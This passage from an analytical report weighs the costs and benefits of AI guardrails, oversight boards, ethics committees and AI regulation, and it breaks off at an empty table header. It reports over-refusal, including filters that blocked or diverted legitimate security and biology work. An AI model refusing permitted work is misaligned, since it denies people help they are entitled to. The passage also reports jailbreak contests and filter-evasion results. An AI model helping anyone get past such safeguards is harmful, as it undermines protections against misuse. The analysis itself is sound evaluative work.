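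The evidence that the newer designs are stronger as a group is somewhat better. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would put them that far ahead of the previous generation less than 5 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes each attempt is independent, but one skilled person may make thousands. Anthropic also changed the contest before testing the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top prize to $35,000 and paying less for attacks that worked on only some questions. The lower payments may have led people to report fewer partial successes.

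A contest can miss attacks too. Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on every question) for the cascade without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The developer designed, ran and graded all these tests, and good results help it to release its models. Outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, have also tested some versions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that participants in a prize programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also disclosed that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

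It may be more realistic to think of filters as increasing the time and effort an attack takes. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break its filters. The 339 participants who got past the filters on at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying, and one entry was a universal jailbreak. The company paid $55,000 in prizes. The person who found the only serious vulnerability in the 2026 system estimated that it took 30 hours. That much work would deter a casual user but not a determined group. But these attackers could quickly find out whether their answers were right, which someone trying to build a weapon could not do.

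An attacker who gets past the guardrails may also receive worse help from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent, but it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent when Cunningham and colleagues used two techniques that evade older filters. The gap between the two techniques suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

It is much less certain how much harm the guardrails prevent. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of someone who needs Claude's help with every step of a long process. Without filters, the person completes each step 95 per cent of the time. With filters, the person gets full help on 60 per cent of steps and partial help, which works half the time, on the rest. The chance of completing a step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77 per cent, and the chance of completing ten steps falls from 60 per cent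 to 7 per cent.

The team calls the model illustrative, and its obvious weakness is that real people who fail at a step can ask again. It also assumes that an AI model without guardrails is very helpful. In the Active Site trial, novices with access to AI models did no better in the laboratory than novices with the internet alone. If that were still true of current models, the filters would prevent little harm from novices, however many attacks they stopped. Anthropic believes it is no longer true. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help.

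### Who gets refused

Refusals affect some users more than others. The 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A research chemist could have a large share of their questions refused, while someone who asks Claude for recipes may never notice the filters. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce the errors by paying for more computing.

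Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 broad filters. The model has the same core as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic said that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

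That figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described it as one, of roughly 5 per cent. It is also a share of sessions, so it can't be compared with the 0.05 per cent for the 2026 filters. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests is probably lower.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it retrained the biology filter and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model in its tests. Users could now ask about lab results or symptoms, but requests in fields such as virology and drug design were still diverted. The company said that the new filter still generally caught harmful content, but did not say how much it missed. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the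 reduction came entirely from removing unnecessary blocks or partly from weakening protection.

The company argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. For users as a group, that would have been worse. If 5 per cent of sessions were worthless for 60 days, the loss would equal three days without the model, and most of those sessions still got an answer from Opus 4.8. Avoiding a delay did less for biologists, who had little use of the new model either way.

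Security professionals complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said it rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the filters. A report reposted by longform.social describes similar trouble for Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, whose routine work investigating incidents went to Opus 4.8. None of these accounts gives the number of requests, so they don't show how common the problem is.

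The filters became stricter for some users after Anthropic suspended the model in June and brought it back. Anthropic said a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic warns that the filters on the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models also check files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues against such filters from the defender's side. He calls the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work the "safety penalty". His main example is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, and this delayed its response. Bianco does not say by how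 long, and he gives no refusal rate, though he advises organisations to start recording their own.

Bianco also argues that the filters don't hold back attackers, who can use openly available models with few restrictions. A filter prevents less harm if the attackers it blocks can get equal help elsewhere. Bianco thinks that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the filters on Fable 5 deny attackers something valuable, whereas if Bianco is right, they deny attackers little and still slow down defenders. Both have a commercial interest in their claims. The answer will also change as open models improve, so a threshold that made sense at launch may be too strict a year later.

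Checking who users are can reduce false alarms for the people most affected by them without loosening filters for everyone. Anthropic, for example, has introduced a programme that gives verified life science professionals more permissive filters. Verification takes staff time, and applicants have to wait for approval.

### Safety training, lost ability and delay

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to measure how often their filters refused harmless questions. Claude refused 3.6 per cent of the requests without any filter, and the filters blocked another 3.4 per cent, nearly doubling the total.

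Filters stopped far more attacks than safety training did on a sample of prompts from people who had attacked the prototype. Training lowered the success rate from about 16 per cent to about 14 per cent. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2 per cent, and filtering both requests and answers lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The sample understates the value of training, because the attackers were working against a model that already had safety training and had probably dropped anything that training alone would stop. Training also covers many harms that these filters don't, such as help with planning a bank robbery. The prototype's filters succeeded partly because they refused so much.

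A refusal rate doesn't measure the whole safety tax, because a safety-trained model might answer a question less well without refusing it. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model on ordinary work with and without the training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a similar comparison for filters. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites Anthropic's launch data, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 per cent of the time on a test involving flaws in the Firefox browser and 83.8 per cent on CyberGym, another security test. Fable 5 scored zero on both.

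The filters thus removed the whole ability, as Anthropic intended, but people who defend software need many of the same skills. The test used a setting that blocked requests outright, whereas the product normally passes them to a weaker model, so users still get some help. In sessions where no request is passed down, Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5, so the loss is limited to the topics the filters cover.

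Delay is harder to price. Cunningham and colleagues report computing costs but no waiting times. Checking an answer as the model writes it should keep the wait short, but a tenth of a second on each of a million requests adds up to about 28 hours. If people lose anything by waiting a tenth of a second, that time would be worth about $830 at $30 an hour.

The computing figure excludes staff costs and the loss of customer privacy. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Staff costs are roughly the same whether a service handles a million requests or a billion, so they are a larger burden for small developers. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, which helps it detect attacks but gives customers less privacy.

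### What would a refusal have to cost?

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is 500 refusals per million requests. Whether the guardrail passes the break-even test depends on what each refusal costs.

The cost of computing can be estimated from public prices. For Fable 5, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,323 tokens in each request, including earlier conversation and files, and 607 in each answer. At those prices, a million exchanges cost about $224,000. One per cent of that is about $2,200, and 23.7 per cent is about $53,000. These estimates are presumably too high, because they use the prices customers pay rather than Anthropic's own costs.

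Nobody knows how much harm the filters prevent, so the table uses three assumed values. The lowest, $10,000 per million requests, would be right if the filters prevented one $1 million incident in every 100 million requests.

| Per million requests | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 3,800 | 500 |
| Extra computing | $53,000 | $2,200 |
| Highest affordable cost per refusal if the filters avert $10,000 | None: computing alone costs more | $16 |
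| Highest affordable cost per refusal if they avert $100,000 | $12 | $196 |
| Highest affordable cost per refusal if they avert $1 million | $249 | $1,996 |

If the filters avert $10,000 in losses, the 2025 version costs more than it saves, even if refusals cost nothing. The 2026 version saves more than it costs as long as the average refusal costs less than $16, or about nine minutes for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour. Most people who get a wrong refusal probably lose less than that, because they can reword the question or look elsewhere.

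A few very expensive refusals can still make the average high. Suppose 490 of the 500 refusals cost $1 each, and the other ten cost $1,000 each because they delay security staff during an attack. The total is $10,490, or about $21 per refusal, and the filters cost more than the failures they prevent. If verified access let those ten users through, the remaining refusals would cost $490, far less than the failures prevented.

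Broad filters like those on Fable 5 have much less room for error. If 5 per cent of sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, that is 50,000 fallbacks per million sessions. If the filters prevented $100,000 of harm per million sessions, an average cost of $2 per fallback would cancel out that benefit, even if computing were free. Many fallbacks surely cost less, because Opus 4.8 can answer most questions well. But even at 10 cents each, 50,000 fallbacks would cost $5,000, more than twice the computing bill for the 2026 filters.

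## Do oversight boards and ethics committees catch enough to justify their cost?

An oversight board may settle only a few dozen questions a year, whereas a guardrail can check a million requests a day. Each of the board's decisions is expensive and may delay a product or a study. To pay for itself, a board needs some of its decisions to affect a great many people or avert a very large loss, and the organisation has to act on them.

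### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, the best-documented board in the technology industry, reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's automated systems make many of those decisions, and some cases concern AI-generated content. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), for example, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician.

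Meta's Oversight Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members are outside experts, and their rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The members also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, which the company may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has committed. The board says Meta contributed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes as a three-year commitment. Together, these sums cover roughly the first five years of casework. In that time the board published more than 200 decisions and made 317 recommendations, according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an assessment by the technology newsletter Platformer. The board issued 65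 decisions in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| What the money bought | Funding | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, first five years | $280 million | 200 | $1,400,000 |
| Decisions in 2024 | $50 million | 65 | $769,000 |
| Decisions in 2024, without summary decisions | $50 million | 34 | $1,471,000 |
| Recommendations, first five years | $280 million | 317 | $883,000 |
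| Recommendations with public proof that Meta carried out all or part | $280 million | 107 | $2,617,000 |

The $50 million for 2024 is a third of the three-year commitment. Actual spending may have been lower, since the board cut its budget that year.

Summary decisions have their own row because, as the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains, they cover cases in which Meta reverses its original decision after the board selects a post for review. There were 31 in 2024, so Meta later acknowledged that its first decision was wrong in at least 48 per cent of that year's cases. The board chooses which cases to hear, so this is not Meta's general error rate.

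The cost of $769,000 per decision would be hard to justify if each decision affected only one Facebook post, but a case can also lead to a change that affects millions of people. On the board's recommendation, Meta now lets users who break a less serious rule for the first time take a short lesson instead of receiving a strike, which can lead to limits on their account. Over three months in early 2025, nearly 3 million users started the lesson and more than 80 per cent finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a strike. If that pace continued for a year, the $50 million would come to about $5 per strike avoided, without counting anything else the board achieved.

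In other ways the calculation is too generous. It leaves out the time Meta's staff spend answering recommendations and gathering data, and it includes changes that Meta might have made without the board. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, credits Meta with implementing 75 per cent of the board's recommendations. The annual report's figure of 74 per cent includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Published information confirmed that Meta had fully carried out 60 recommendations and partly carried out 47, together 34 per cent of the total.

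Even when Meta changes a rule, the effect is hard to measure. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found 19.5 per cent more daily posts containing the word from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. But Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024, and his supporters would probably have used the word more often under any rule. A comparison with a platform that had not changed its rules would help separate the two effects. According to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*, Meta does not always share its internal data, so the board sometimes has to rely on other sources.

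The board decides too few cases to correct many individual mistakes. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024, or about 8,600 for each decision. For comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and social media platforms under European Union law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could examine the content. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, so it may correct fewer mistakes than that figure suggests.

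The board also has little say over failures that never reach it as cases. Platformer criticised it for staying silent in 2025 when the public learned that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, told Platformer that the board's reliance on Meta's money makes members less willing to push back. She reluctantly gave the board a C, but said she would still have set it up.

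The trust protects only the money that Meta has already committed. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and might stop it after 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* later announced money to keep the board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the new contribution at $13 million.

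Meta can also leave a recommendation undone for years. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after another Brazilian election with moderation errors, the board complained that Meta still had not published them.

### Boards that can only advise

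Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019. Its eight members could advise the company but not block anything, and they were due to meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met, so it prevented nothing, though its direct cost was presumably tiny.

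Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had more success with a similar arrangement. It set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off.

In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

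The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote had not, but members can resign only once. Axon's restraint on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. The board's advice may have helped to delay the technology by six years. That delay had some value if the early systems would have led to many wrongful stops. Nobody has estimated how many there would have been, and no figure for the board's budget is available.

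An advisory board's value depends on whether the company follows its advice. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of launching a product that causes a $50 million loss, and a board would spot the problem half the time. If the company always followed the board's advice, the board would reduce the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.5 × $50 million = $2.5 million a year. A board that costs $1 million a year would therefore cover its cost if the company followed at least 40 per cent of its warnings. Companies are probably least inclined to follow the most important warnings, because those concern products they badly want to launch.

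### Boards that can dismiss or delay

OpenAI's board had far more power than Axon's. In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a large share sale, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

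The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but using it could have led nearly all of the company's staff to leave. It is unclear what loss the dismissal would have prevented. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode shows that a board can endanger its company by using its strongest power, but it does not show whether directors can recognise a dangerous model.

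OpenAI created a safety and security committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It can delay a model's release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. That power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive and much easier to use. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

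A committee that never delays anything costs little more than its members' time. A delay is much more expensive. Suppose a committee holds back a model for two weeks, and the model would bring in $100 million of profit a month. The company loses up to $50 million, though some customers will buy later. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of a $5 billion failure by one percentage point. But a committee can't reliably tell a one-point reduction from a reduction of a tenth of a point, which would justify a delay of less than two days.

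Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to appoint a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They do not approve individual models, so any effect on safety depends on whom they appoint and what those directors do. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's most visible actions have been appointments, including the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments do not show whether the company has behaved differently as a result.

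### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that includes a role for company boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of directors receives reports from all of them. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

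The wording on the committee, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does not include an explicit power to block a release. A company could grant that power in its own rules, as OpenAI has done. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may mean something quite different from another's.

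According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The audit is not required by law, and a company that skips it faces no legal penalty.

The auditor's added value depends on how many flaws it finds that the internal team missed. If a company's controls have 100 flaws and the internal team finds 90, an equally good auditor who works independently should find nine of the remaining ten. An auditor who mostly rereads the internal team's tests might find one, and could charge the same fee. To judge the accord, outsiders would need to know how many problems each layer found that the earlier ones had missed, and how many releases the company delayed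 as a result.

### What research ethics committees cost

Universities and hospitals have used ethics committees for much longer than technology companies have, and researchers have studied those committees more closely. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. The board reads the research plan, weighs the risks to participants and checks how researchers will obtain consent. It can demand changes or reject the study.

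Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues estimated in the mid-2000s that ethics committees cost American academic medical centres from less than $200,000 to more than $4 million a year. The estimate excludes the time researchers spend preparing applications or waiting for an answer.

Ethics review can also impose large costs on researchers, as Lee Green and colleagues showed in 2006. They wanted to run an observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and each clinic's committee had to review the same protocol. Over 19 months, the team spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals, or 109 hours per clinic, which would cost about $281,000 at $60 an hour. The median approval took 286 days, with a range of 52 to 798 days.

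The committees also disagreed about what the study needed. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky for participants. Either the other 42 committees missed a real danger, or the study was as harmless as most of them evidently thought, in which case the rejection was a false alarm and many of the full reviews were unnecessary.

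Most of the work in 43 reviews of one protocol is repetition, so each additional review adds little, although a committee may know something about its own patients that others don't. Since January 2020, US rules have required a single committee to review most federally funded multi-site studies. This removes much of the duplicated work, but it also makes the outcome depend more on which committee gets the protocol.

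The harm these committees prevent is much less clear. In 2011, Lindsay Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American committees. The studies gave plenty of evidence on how the committees work, how long they take and how much they differ, but very little on whether they protect participants.

Better evidence would be hard to get. Suppose one participant in 10,000 would suffer a serious, avoidable injury without review, and committees prevent half of those injuries. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 470,000 participants in reviewed studies and the same number in unreviewed ones. No government is likely to allow the unreviewed studies, so the lack of proof doesn't mean that committees do nothing.

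### Lives lost to delay

Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a method in 2011 for estimating how many people die because ethics review delays medical research. If a new treatment saves lives each month and review postpones its arrival, people it would have saved die during the wait. These deaths don't appear in any committee's records because the victims never took part in the study. Whitney and Schneider argue that delaying research on common fatal diseases can cause very large numbers of deaths.

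Suppose a treatment would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and ethics review causes a three-month delay in the trial that proves it works. If that delays doctors' adoption of the treatment by the same three months, 2,500 more people die. The US Department of Transportation values each expected death prevented at $14.2 million, which puts the loss at $35.5 billion, many thousands of times what any committee costs to run.

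That calculation assumes the treatment works, which nobody knows when the committee meets. If only one trial in ten leads to a treatment that works, the expected loss is 250 lives per trial. Researchers may also spend part of the three months waiting for funding or supplies, so the review might add only one month. The expected loss is then about 83 lives, still worth roughly $1.2 billion.

Few protocols have this much potential to save lives. Delaying a survey of shopping habits, for example, only takes up some of the researchers' time. The estimate therefore supports reviewing trials of potentially life-saving treatments quickly more than it supports abolishing committees. Even faster review would save few lives if doctors take years to adopt a new treatment for other reasons.

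Defenders of ethics committees reply that this approach leaves out two benefits, the first of which is deterrence. A researcher who expects a committee to reject a dangerous study may never propose it. Even a committee that approves every protocol could therefore be preventing harm, though nobody can count the studies it deterred.

The other is public trust. If people fear that researchers will mistreat them, fewer will volunteer. A trial that takes 20 months to recruit its participants would take about 22 if recruitment fell by 10 per cent. That two-month delay would be longer than the one month of review in the example, and the same loss of trust could delay many other trials at the same time.

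Unethical research can also harm people outside the study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that news of the study made Black men less willing to see doctors and cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. Preventing even one such scandal would justify a great deal of delay. But the estimate doesn't measure the chance that a committee would have stopped the study, and officials who reviewed it in 1969 let it continue.

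### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Research ethics committees mostly consider risks to study participants. An AI project can also harm people outside the study, for example if police later use its software to track protesters. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to consider such risks. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, evaluates the program's first year.

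The review applied to a large university grant programme for AI research. Applicants wrote a short statement about the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and, where necessary, discussed them with the researchers. The university released no money until the process was complete. This gave the panel leverage before the work began, when changing a plan costs far less than withdrawing a finished product.

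The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a failure to involve the people affected, unrepresentative data and possible misuse. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of respondents felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, but the survey was small and the true share could be from 37 to 77 per cent. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

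This is unusually good evidence for an ethics board, but there was no comparison group of similar projects that went without review, and some researchers might have changed their plans anyway. The respondents' funding also depended on the process they were judging, which may have made their answers more favourable. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes, which suggests that its staff find the burden tolerable but does not show that the projects do less harm.

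Such a review could be cheap. Assuming, as a rough estimate, that each proposal took 20 hours of the applicants' and reviewers' time at $100 an hour, the 41 reviews would cost $82,000. If 58 per cent of the projects changed, that would be about $3,400 per changed project. The reviews would break even if one change in 100 prevented $340,000 of harm. A review that delayed a grant by several months would cost much more.

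### Surveys of corporate boards

Surveys sometimes link board attention to success with AI. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a consulting firm's survey of directors and executives, found that 63 per cent of organisations with high returns from AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13 per cent of those with low returns and 26 per cent overall. Protiviti recommends that boards make AI a standing agenda item.

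The figures fit the opposite explanation equally well. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 organisations all have either high or low returns. For 26 per cent of all boards to discuss AI at every meeting, 260 organisations must have high returns and 740 low ones. About 164 boards in the high-return group (63 per cent) and 96 in the low-return group (13 per cent) then discuss AI at every meeting. Of these 260 boards, 63 per cent have high returns, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The percentages are the same in both directions, so they cannot show whether the high returns or the regular discussions came first.

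A profitable AI project gives directors more to discuss. Large companies may also have more money for AI and more board time to discuss it, in which case neither causes the other. The respondents judged their own returns, and Protiviti sells governance advice.

Financial return is also the wrong measure of a safety layer. A board that stops a risky product may lower the company's return that year but prevent a much larger loss. Protiviti's published findings don't compare how many harmful failures the two groups had.

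Research on governance inside organisations has not settled the question. In *Bridging the Gap*, a master's dissertation reviewing 38 studies, Lee (2026) concludes that how well AI governance works depends on context and that it needs enforceable accountability. This fits what happened at Google and Axon and suggests that a committee that exists only on paper will achieve little.

A large company could produce stronger evidence itself. It could introduce an ethics review in half of its product teams, chosen at random, and in the other half a year later. During that year, it could compare the two groups' serious incidents, delays and abandoned projects. The most serious failures would be too rare to show up, but the company would at least learn what the review costs and whether it prevents more common ones.

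## What does it cost to follow AI governance rules?

Companies choose whether to have an ethics board, but governments are starting to require tests, records and human oversight. Many of these duties are new or have not yet taken effect, so most published cost figures are forecasts.

### How to build an estimate

An analyst estimates how many hours a rule will take, multiplies them by an hourly wage and adds outside fees, such as the price of an audit. The number of firms or products the rule covers then gives a total for the economy:

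total cost = (hours × wage + fees) × number covered + cost of delay

The main estimates for AI rules leave out the cost of delay.

The most disputed estimate concerns the European Union's AI Act, which puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, produced it for the European Commission in the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Going task by task, they estimated that compliance would take 343 hours a year for each system, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour. Data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time post add €18,300, for a total of €29,277, or about 17 per cent of the €170,000 they took as the value of a typical AI system.

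The EU-wide estimate divides forecast AI investment by €170,000 to get a number of systems, then multiplies that number by the cost per system. The same hours and wage can produce very different totals. Each row below changes one assumption from the row above.

| Assumption | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| The rules cover every AI system, firms do none of the work already, and investment grows fast | €31.3 billion |
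| Firms already do some of the work | €24.2 billion |
| Only 10 per cent of systems are high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| Investment grows more slowly | €1.0 billion |

The share of high-risk systems matters most, and it is a guess. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that, according to the study itself, the true share is unknown.

### The €31 billion dispute

Mueller took the title of *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* from the first row of the table. He presented that sum as the cost of the Act and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson call "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*. The study's own researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the main duties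 apply only to high-risk systems, and that the 17 per cent applies only to firms that do not already do any of the required work. Both objections are correct about what the study's figures mean.

Mueller's other figure, up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product, is harder to dismiss. It includes the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. CEPS had estimated that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, and said that including it would be "misleading". A company that makes medical devices may already have them, but Voss objects that start-ups have to build the system from scratch, which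 makes €29,277 far too low for them.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) uses lower figures than its contractors' study. It puts the total at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, with compliance checks costing perhaps another 2–5 per cent. The top of that range fits the study's fast-growth forecast for 2025: if 15 per cent of €66.3 billion goes to high-risk AI and compliance takes 5 per cent of that, the cost is €497 million. But 5 per cent of a €170,000 system is only €8,500, less than a third of the study's figure. A cost table in the Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists a one-off cost of €6,000–7,000 per application and a recurring cost of €5,000–8,000, so a single year's bill could well exceed €8,500.

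Industry figures have stayed high. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports that DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates the cost at €3.3 billion a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts initial costs for a firm with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the expected cost of applying the Act's technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for small and medium-sized firms.

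None of these forecasts for high-risk systems has been tested in practice. In July 2026, the EU's Omnibus, a law that simplifies several digital rules, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. When the Commission proposed the wider package in November 2025, it claimed savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 across rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. Part of any saving on AI comes from the delay itself. At €29,277 a year, a 16-month delay saves about €39,000 per system, less anything the firm has already spent on preparing. People whose exams or job applications a system assesses also go without the protection for those 16 months, a loss that the administrative savings don't include.

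### Large models

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and these began to apply in August 2025. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, estimated that complying with a strict European Parliament draft of the Act would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. For the smallest model it considered, compliance would cost about €824,000, against an investment of €60.7 million. That consists of €362,500 for five people to run internal tests for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For the largest, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, against an investment of nearly €2 billion.

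The Future Society deliberately used high salaries for the testers, but some of its other choices lower the percentages. The €60.7 million investment includes €41.4 million for a year of staff costs, a figure The Future Society derived from OpenAI's spending in 2022 and applied to models of every size. If a developer spent €5 million on staff instead, compliance would cost about 3.3 per cent of the investment. The investment also includes the full price of the chips, although a developer can use them for several models.

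Delay could cost developers more than compliance itself. If the largest model would earn €100 million a month, holding it back for half a day would cost more than the €1.4 million compliance bill. The Future Society used its result to argue for stricter rules, while Mueller used his to argue against them. The Future Society's figures are based on a draft of the law and can be checked only against what developers have spent since August 2025.

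### California's 120 hours

California estimated the cost of draft rules that would require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data, including automated decisions about jobs and housing. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists assumed each firm would spend 120 hours on the work in the first year. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per firm.

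In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, tested these choices. He tried a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, since many small firms would hire outside help. He also prompted three language models to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. The estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours.

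| Hours per firm | Hourly rate | Firms covered | First-year cost |
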